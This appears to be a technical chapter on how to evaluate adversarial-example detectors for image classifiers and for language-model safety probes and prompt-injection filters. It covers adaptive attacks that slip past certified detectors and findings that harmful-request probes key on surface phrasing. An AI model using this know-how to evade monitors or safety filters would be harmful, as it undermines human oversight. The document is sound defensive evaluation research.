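The perturbation detector's TPR is lowest at a budget of 0.1, where it misses the largest share of successful attacks. The risk is greater at 0.3 and 0.5, where the classifier is easier to fool and more attacks get through. At 1.0, evasion drops to 0.8%, but on ResNet-50 the detector also rejects 54.8% of clean images.

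An attacker can often choose among many images, so even a 1.8% evasion rate can be a serious weakness. If each of 100 images had an independent 1.8% chance of evading detection, the probability that at least one got through would be about 84%. An attacker with full knowledge can also find out which one works before submitting anything.

The zeros on CIFAR-10 also need caution. If each is based on about 500 successful attacks, as in the test with the basic attack, a detector that misses 0.6% of such attacks would still show no misses one time in 20. This sampling error concerns only the attack that was run. The perturbation detector refuses an input exactly when its own ten-step search finds a change of class. A large margin makes that search harder, but the adaptive attack did not target the search directly. Another attack might get more images through, so the evasion rates are a lower limit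 on what an attacker could achieve.

### How the attack changes cert%

The adaptive attack had a larger effect on cert%, the share of successful attacks that the detector provably rejects. The ImageNet figures for the basic attack are again based on the assumption that the model is ResNet-50.

| Data set and detector, budget 0.1 | Basic attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack, stronger estimate |
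|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, perturbation | 76.4% | 9.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, centroid | 75.0% | 8.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, perturbation | 20.4% | 2.8% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet, centroid | 63.8% | 11.6% | 92.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the proof now covered fewer than one in ten refusals. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker cannot get around the certificate by changing the method of attack. That is true for examples that meet the condition L′ ≥ L*, but the attacker can choose examples that do not.

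The formulas suggest why so few did. When an attack uses the whole budget, the perturbation detector's condition holds only if the defender's search lowers the score margin by at least the sum of the original and altered images' margins. The adaptive attack maximises that sum with 100 steps, while the defender's search has at most ten. The stronger estimate, from a longer search, restores most of the coverage. On ImageNet, it must also have caught more attacks, since cert% cannot exceed the TPR and its cert% of 89.1% is higher than the basic detector's TPR of 87.4%.

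### Successful attacks and all attempts

The same experiment can produce very different headline figures, depending on which attempts the tester counts. For the perturbation detector on ImageNet at a budget of 0.1, 1,000 adaptive attempts divide as follows:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The classifier's answer does not change | 859 |
| The answer changes and the detector refuses the image | 123 |
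| The answer changes and the detector accepts the image | 18 |

The detector refuses 87.4% of the 141 attacks that would succeed without it. A developer could also correctly report that the system stopped 98.2% of all 1,000 attempts, but that figure includes the 859 attempts (85.9%) that would have failed without the detector.

Another option is to count how many of the 1,000 altered images the detector refuses, whether or not their class changed. This usually makes a good detector look bad, because the count includes failed attempts, which the detector doesn't need to refuse since the classifier's answer hasn't changed. If the detector refused failed attempts at its clean FPR of 9.0%, it would refuse about 200 images in total, or 20%. Reporting the TPR among successful attacks, together with the share of attempts that succeed, avoids both distortions.

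### The budget in another norm

A certificate in one norm gives only limited cover in another. Cullen and colleagues state the conversion as a theorem. For an input with d values, an lp certificate of radius r covers lq changes up to

r · min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1).

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an l2 certificate of 0.5 covers any l∞ perturbation up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009 (2.3/255). If every value moves by slightly more than that, the l2 change exceeds 0.5 and the certificate no longer rules out a successful attack, although the attack may still fail.

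Many CIFAR-10 evaluations use an l∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, so a detector certified in l2 would need at least that budget to cover all such attacks. On the ordinary VGG16, the centroid detector already refuses 99.7% of clean images at an l2 budget of 1.0.

The gap widens with the size of the image. For an ImageNet input with about 150,000 values, an l2 certificate of 0.5 covers l∞ changes of only 0.33/255, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. In the opposite direction, an l∞ certificate of 8/255 covers l2 changes up to 0.031 at any image size, because an attacker can put the whole l2 change into one value.

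The l2 budgets that Zhang and colleagues tested are probably too small to cover stickers on traffic signs, although they argue that l2 budgets already cover many practical threats, including these stickers. A sticker that covers 5 × 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image changes 75 values, and if each moves by half its range, the l2 change is about 4.3. The largest CIFAR-10 budget they tested was 1.0. A buyer who worries about stickers needs a test with stickers or a certificate for patches.

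### Comparing a claim with robust classifiers

Running a strong adaptive attack takes skill and time, but Tramèr's reduction offers a quicker check that uses only the published rates. The reduction turns a detector robust at distance ε into a slow classifier robust at ε/2, with robust accuracy at least as high as the detector's. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

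To apply the check, the reader needs a robust accuracy for the detector, which counts a refused clean input as an error. Many papers give only separate rates, but these imply a lower limit:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − clean error − FPR − share of attacks missed.

The rates reported for a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues were a clean error of 5%, a false positive rate of up to 20%, and up to 19% of attacks missed at an l2 budget of 4.0. Subtracting these from 100% gives a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% at that budget.

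The table shows six of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked, by Grosse, Feinman, Miller, Raghuram, Roth and Jha, each with colleagues:

| Detector | Data set and budget | Robust accuracy claimed | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST, l∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10, l2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10, l2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10, l2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
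| Roth | CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet, l∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Of the 14 claims, all but Roth's and Jha's exceeded the best classifier. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks. Raghuram's group used adaptive attacks, but claimed robustness on MNIST at an l2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often replace the image with a genuine picture of a different digit, which a detector should not reject.

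The classifier figures date from 2021, and better classifiers raise the level at which a claim becomes suspicious, so it matters how far each claim exceeds the corresponding figure. If every classifier figure were ten points higher, nine of the 12 claims would still exceed it. The exceptions are the claims of Grosse and Feinman and one by Yu and colleagues, who claimed 7% where the best classifier had 5%.

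The check also works on recent results. On ViT-B/16 at an l2 budget of 1.0, Zhang and colleagues measured a TPR of 93.1% and an FPR of 11.2% for A²D, which measures how hard it is to change an input's class. If the classifier mislabels 20% of clean images, these rates imply a robust accuracy of about 62%. Tramèr's figure for ImageNet classifiers at half that budget is 54%. Progress since 2021 could explain so small an excess, but it is still a reason to ask for an adaptive test before relying on the TPR. The centroid detector has a higher TPR, 99.3%, but it rejects so many clean images (an FPR of 26.6%) that its implied robust accuracy is about 53%, which is not suspicious.

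A claim can pass the check and still be false. The performance claimed for Roth's detector was below what the best classifier could achieve, but later attacks broke the detector. The check also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch's size does not. It can't be applied to a paper that reports only a summary score, because the conversion requires a TPR and FPR at a stated threshold.

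### What the reduction implies for certified detectors

A claim of high robustness is less suspicious for a certified detector. With unlimited computation, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every input within the perturbation budget, so record certified accuracy from an inefficient classifier would not be surprising.

Even so, the certified results of the time closely fit the factor of two. Tramèr compared the CIFAR-10 detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with the best certified classifier at half the budget. The detector had a certified robust accuracy of 37% at an l∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 39% for the classifier at 4/255. The detector's accuracy was 32% at 16/255, compared with 33% for the classifier at 8/255.

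SortNet has since raised the second of these classifier figures to 40.39%. Converting SortNet to a detector is efficient because computing its certified radius takes one run of the network. If the system refuses every input with a radius of at most 8/255, two accepted inputs with different labels must be more than 16/255 apart. The resulting detector has a certified robust accuracy of 40.39% at 16/255, compared with the 32% that Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached by training for detection. A builder should therefore compare a new certified detector with the best certified classifier at half the budget, as well as with other detectors.

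### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails to evade the detector, either the detector is good or the attack is poor. A simple check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change the input. An attack that still fails has a fault, since an attacker with no limit can replace the input altogether.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a more demanding test, which plants adversarial examples and checks whether the attack finds any. For each clean image, the tester does the following:

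1. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its limit. Among those at the limit, keep only versions that the detector accepts.
2. Keep all the classifier's layers except the last, and train a new last layer that puts the inner versions in one class and the versions at the limit in another. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
3. Run the original attack on this new classifier together with the unchanged detector.

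Every version at the limit is now an undetected adversarial example, so a competent attack should find at least one. The attack's score is the share of images for which it finds one, and Zimmermann's group requires a score of 0.95 to pass.

An attack that ignores the detector could still pass, because the detector may rarely refuse anything on this artificial task. A sound attack must therefore also pass a second, inverted test, in which the tester plants versions that the detector refuses and reverses the detector's decisions. The attack then has to find an input that the original detector would refuse.

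Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to 13 published defences. Three were detectors, which they set to a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. The original evaluations of 11 defences failed. For a detector by Yang and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one, because it did not account for the detector. A new attack that accounted for the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

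The fault can also lie in the software. In the evaluation of Sarkar and colleagues' detector-free defence, the attack scored 0.04. The code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, so the attack was working against a network that kept changing. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

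The test wrongly passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack tried to change the label that the classifier had predicted instead of the correct label, so on some images it corrected the classifier's error. The test could not detect this flaw because its artificial classifier makes no errors. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Testers should therefore run a random search with as many tries as the real attack, and disregard a pass unless the attack does much better than the random search.

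Four improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist. Passing the test is necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient. The method also assumes that the classifier's last layer is linear, so other designs need their own version of it.

It is also worth attacking a fully certified detector to check its assumptions and code. A single undetected attack within the budget would show that the Lipschitz constant, the threshold, the arithmetic or the program is wrong. The SortNet detector is a good candidate because its published threshold may rely on a constant that holds only in the l∞ norm. Its TPR of 100% in the original experiment is weak evidence because the basic attack used there is not designed to produce large margins. An attack that maximises the wrong-class margin would be a better test. If it found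 a successful example within the l2 budget whose margin exceeded √2 · ε, the claimed guarantee would be false.

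## Choosing the benign data, the class balance and the summary measure

Even when the attacks are strong, a test is unfair if the benign inputs differ from the adversarial ones in length, style or origin, because a detection metric can separate the two groups by that difference alone. For example, if a tester stores clean photographs as JPEG files and attacked ones in a lossless format, a metric that responds to JPEG compression would separate them perfectly. That metric would be useless on a service where every upload is a JPEG.

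### Benign inputs from another source

Much of the recent evidence concerns detectors for language models. Some are filters that read only the text, and others are activation probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier that used features from inside Llama-3.1-8B identified which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. If a tester takes benign prompts from some datasets and malicious prompts from others, a detector can score well by recognising the dataset.

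Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar weakness in tests of probes for prompt injection. They scored texts using only their length and position in the conversation, and got an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.98. The area is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

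Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that detect harmful requests. Such requests are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because nobody has altered them, but the tests have the same structure. When the training and test prompts came from the same pair of datasets, one benign and one harmful, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on datasets they had not seen in training. The table shows the results as refusal rates:

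| Model | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Harmful prompts refused, HarmBench | Harmful prompts refused, AdvBench | Benign prompts refused, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.4% | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

On Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the harmful dataset ForbiddenQuestions rejected a larger share of benign prompts than of harmful ones, despite near-perfect scores on familiar data. Probes trained on another harmful dataset, BeaverTailsEval, did better but still caught less than half of the unfamiliar harmful prompts.

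### Benign inputs that resemble attacks

A matched benign set resembles the attacks in everything except what makes them attacks. To build one, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request and keep its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes refused between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests to remove the attack-like phrasing, and most of the refusals disappeared. These are the results for requests from AdvBench:

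| Model | Harmless requests refused | Same requests refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes also flagged as harmful 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn phrasing and trigger words, not harmfulness. But the training data included no harmless prompts phrased like attacks, so nothing in training discouraged the probes from relying on phrasing.

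Kale and Vishwanath changed only the training data, adding two kinds of matched benign examples: the same conversation without the injection, and harmless text formatted like an injection. Across six models, at the default threshold, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on injection-free conversations and from 92–98% to 3–16% on the harmless look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% without the new data. The activations therefore contain a usable signal, at least for prompt injection, and much of the poor performance came from the training data. In applications not seen in training, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied with the model and how the threshold was set.

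A tester can also change one feature of a benign input at a time. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting a single word or word fragment that is common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40–50%, while inserting a matched neutral one did not. Position also affected refusals. When testers joined two benign tasks in one prompt, the defended models often refused the second more than half the time, and up to 90% of the time, although they handled the same task correctly on its own.

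*InjecGuard* (2024) describes an automatic way to build such a test set, called NotInject. A program ranks words by their frequency in benign and in malicious prompts and selects those whose ranks differ most. A language model then writes benign sentences around these words, and a further check removes any harmful ones. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) cautions that artificial examples like these can understate the problem. Training on hand-picked difficult examples removed false refusals on similar inputs, but most false refusals remained on security-related benign prompts from public collections. Builders who train a detector on benign prompts that resemble attacks therefore have to test it on such prompts from a different source.

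A matched set doesn't give the FPR that an operator will see, because most benign traffic does not resemble an attack. Suppose a detector refuses 1% of ordinary benign inputs and 95% of benign inputs that look like attacks, and these look-alikes make up 1% of benign traffic. The overall FPR is 1.94%, and about half of the false refusals fall on look-alikes. A report needs to give both the overall FPR and the FPR on look-alikes, because a security engineer who writes such prompts all day could hardly use this system, even though its overall rate looks tolerable.

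### An image detector on new domains and new attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tests its detector, SAEgis, in three settings. In the in-domain setting, the developers choose features, set the threshold and test on images from one collection. In the cross-domain setting, they test on a different collection, for example moving from everyday photographs to medical images. In the cross-attack setting, they keep the same collection but test on a newer attack than the one used to choose the features. In each test, the clean and attacked images come from the same collection, so a detector cannot score well by recognising the source.

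The table gives the average TPR / FPR over nine in-domain, 12 cross-domain and six cross-attack tests. Each FPR is calculated from the reported precision. PIP, one of the detectors compared, prompts the model with an irrelevant question about the image and classifies the resulting attention pattern.

| Detector | In-domain | Cross-domain | Cross-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.0% / 2.2% | 96.2% / 7.8% | 95.8% / 1.3% |
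| Average activations, three layers | 98.6% / 2.4% | 99.9% / 47.4% | 96.8% / 0.7% |
| PIP | 92.4% / 2.0% | 70.4% / 2.0% | 83.2% / 2.0% |

The three detectors look similar in-domain. On a new collection, the detector that compares average activations refuses almost half of the clean images, while PIP keeps its false positive rate (FPR) but misses 30% of attacks. SAEgis transfers best, though its FPR is nearly four times the 2% target. It did worst when moved from medical images to NIPS17, a collection of natural images, where it refused 22 of 100 clean images.

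The developers plotted the scores for some of the failures and found two causes. On new collections, the clean scores sometimes shifted as a group, making the old threshold too low or too high. An operator can correct this by recalibrating on clean images from the new collection. Recalibration does not help with the other cause, the overlap between clean and attacked scores noted earlier for the cross-attack test.

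The cross-attack results are also narrower than they appear. The two newer attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, activate nearly the same features in the first layer that SAEgis uses, so testing on both is close to testing on one. None of the tests changes the collection and the attack together, as a real attacker might. *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable double change on a detector for attacks on language models. The detector caught 78.1% of attacks from a category it had not seen in training, but 5.0% when the model was also new and the detector kept its old threshold.

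### What an equal mix does to precision and F1

Many papers summarise a detector with F1, which combines precision with the TPR:

F1 = 2 · precision · TPR / (precision + TPR).

Precision depends on how common attacks are, so F1 does too. With equal numbers of benign and adversarial inputs, a detector that refuses everything has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. A single-layer version of the average-activation detector refused all 200 images in two of the cross-domain tests and still has an F1 of 66.6 in the results table.

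The mix of adversarial and benign inputs can even change which detector looks best. The next table recalculates F1 from the cross-domain rates above for a service where one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the same mix used earlier to work out what an operator can infer from a refusal.

| Detector | F1, equal mix | Precision, 1 in 1,000 | F1, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | 94.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
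| Average activations, three layers | 82.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| PIP | 79.4% | 3.4% | 6.5% |

PIP moves from last place to first because it has the lowest FPR. It also misses far more attacks than the other two, so it is not the best choice for every operator. A buyer who compared only the published F1 scores would not see this trade-off.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when attacks are rare. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A program that predicted failure for every submission would be 99.2% accurate in the first phase and 99.7% in the second without identifying a single successful attack.

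### High ROC area with a low TPR

The ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. Its area does not depend on the mix of inputs, but it gives equal weight to thresholds that no operator would use. Consider two detectors whose high scores are suspicious:

- Detector A gives every attack the same score, which is higher than the scores of 95% of benign inputs and lower than those of the other 5%.
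- Detector B gives 30% of attacks a score higher than any benign input gets. It scores the remaining attacks as if they were benign.

| Detector | ROC area | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0.65 | 31% | 34% |

Detector A ranks an attack above a random benign input 95% of the time, but it cannot catch any attack without also refusing the 5% of benign inputs that score higher. An operator who can tolerate an FPR of only 1% should choose B, even though its area under the ROC curve is much smaller.

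Published detectors show the same pattern. Among the earlier prompt-injection filters compared in *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard had the largest ROC area, 0.874, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at low FPRs. Even InjecGuard caught only 20.4% at an FPR of 1%, while the PromptShield filter caught 94.8%. In tests by Guo and colleagues, an adapted version of an earlier probe had an area of 0.961 but caught 32.1% of attacks, and a simpler score with an area of 0.927 caught 2.2%. The thresholds in those tests were somewhat stricter than the 1% target, which explains part of the shortfall. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports the TPR at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the area.

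Pooling results from several sources can also inflate the area. Guo and colleagues tried to predict from a model's activations whether an attack would succeed. The area was 0.656 with all records pooled, but averaged 0.512, barely better than chance, when they calculated it separately for each combination of attack and model. Some combinations succeed more often than others, so a score that varies with the combination can rank successes above failures in the pooled data without distinguishing them within any combination.

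An average detection rate can also hide types of attack that a detector misses. In the same study, a classifier that saw only the text caught 92.7% of attacks on average but none of the attacks of one type. The main detector, MechAudit, averaged 81.1%, but Guo and colleagues recommend it because it caught at least 50.4% of the attacks of each of the 40 types. That minimum is itself an average over five models, and on one of them, Qwen3-4B, MechAudit caught none of the attacks that hide a trigger in the training instructions.

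### Thresholds chosen on the test set

Threshold leakage occurs when the tester chooses the threshold on the test data and then reports results on the same data. It can make a useless metric look informative. Suppose a metric gives random scores to 100 benign and 100 adversarial inputs. At the threshold that looks best on those 200 inputs, the true positive rate will exceed the false positive rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If the builder tries 20 such metrics and keeps the best, the typical gap grows to about 18 points, though it would average zero on new data.

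Choosing the threshold from benign test inputs alone does less harm. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) does this for prompt-injection detectors and states that the practice favours them, since an operator would have to choose the threshold in advance. One of its test sets contains 585 benign tool outputs, the texts that an agent reads from its tools. At most five of them can score above a threshold set for an FPR of 1%, so the reported FPR meets the target for any detector. The true rate could be as high as 1.8%, by the 95% binomial bound used earlier for calibration.

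Guo and colleagues require the tester to fit the threshold on a separate set and freeze it before scoring the final attacks. They set it using the highest-scoring group of benign inputs, so that a large, easy group cannot mask false positives in a small, difficult one. With a target FPR of 1%, the measured rate was between 0.46% and 0.57% on four models and 1.55% on the fifth, DeepSeek-R1-7B. Guo and colleagues describe the procedure as guaranteeing the 1% limit, but the fifth model exceeded it. A threshold chosen on the test set would have produced an FPR of 1% on all five models, and this failure would not have been visible.

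Other settings can leak in the same way. SAEgis takes its layers and number of features from preliminary experiments with FOA-Attack, moving from NIPS17 to medical images. That combination is also one of the 12 cross-domain tests, and its result favours SAEgis if the experiments used the same test images.

### How many inputs the claim rests on

Zhang and colleagues report an FPR of 3.6% for their centroid detector on ViT-B/16. They tested it on 500 images, so the rate represents 18 refusals, and its exact 95% binomial interval runs from 2.1% to 5.6%. At those rates, a service that receives a million inputs, 1,000 of them adversarial, would refuse between about 21,000 and 56,000 benign inputs. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, but rerunning a detector on the same images does not enlarge the sample.

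Even so, 500 images are enough to support the comparison with A²D. Its FPR of 11.2% corresponds to 56 refusals, and its interval of 8.6% to 14.3% lies entirely above the other interval. But showing an FPR of 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign images.

The TPR can be based on far fewer inputs, because it counts only successful attacks. Zhang's basic attack succeeds 4.7% of the time on ImageNet, so 500 images would give about 24 successful attacks. A detector that caught all 24 would have a measured TPR of 100%, but its true TPR could be as low as 88%.

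The method of computing the interval matters when a detector makes no errors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses the bootstrap, which redraws the test inputs at random many times and recalculates the rate each time. If a detector refuses none of the 339 injection-free outputs in one of the test sets, every redrawn sample will also contain no refusals, so the bootstrap interval will be 0% to 0%, whereas the binomial upper bound is 0.9%.

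The refusal rate also depends on whether the tester counts outputs or tasks. The same study reports the share of tasks with at least one refused output, because an agent may read many outputs to complete one task. If a benign task involves ten outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of refusal, the task has a 9.6% chance of at least one refusal.

### What a report should state

To check a claim that a metric separates adversarial from benign inputs, a reader needs:

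- the source of the benign and adversarial inputs, and any difference in how the tester processed them
- the score of a trivial baseline, such as text length or word counts, on the same test
- the FPR on ordinary benign inputs, on inputs that resemble attacks, and on a collection that the builder did not use
- the attacks, their budget and norm, and whether they took the detector into account
- the TPR and FPR at one stated threshold, with the number of successful attacks and benign inputs behind each
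- the data that the builder used to choose the threshold and other settings, and whether these stayed fixed during the test
- the worst result for any attack, collection or model, as well as the average
- the precision at the share of attacks that the operator expects
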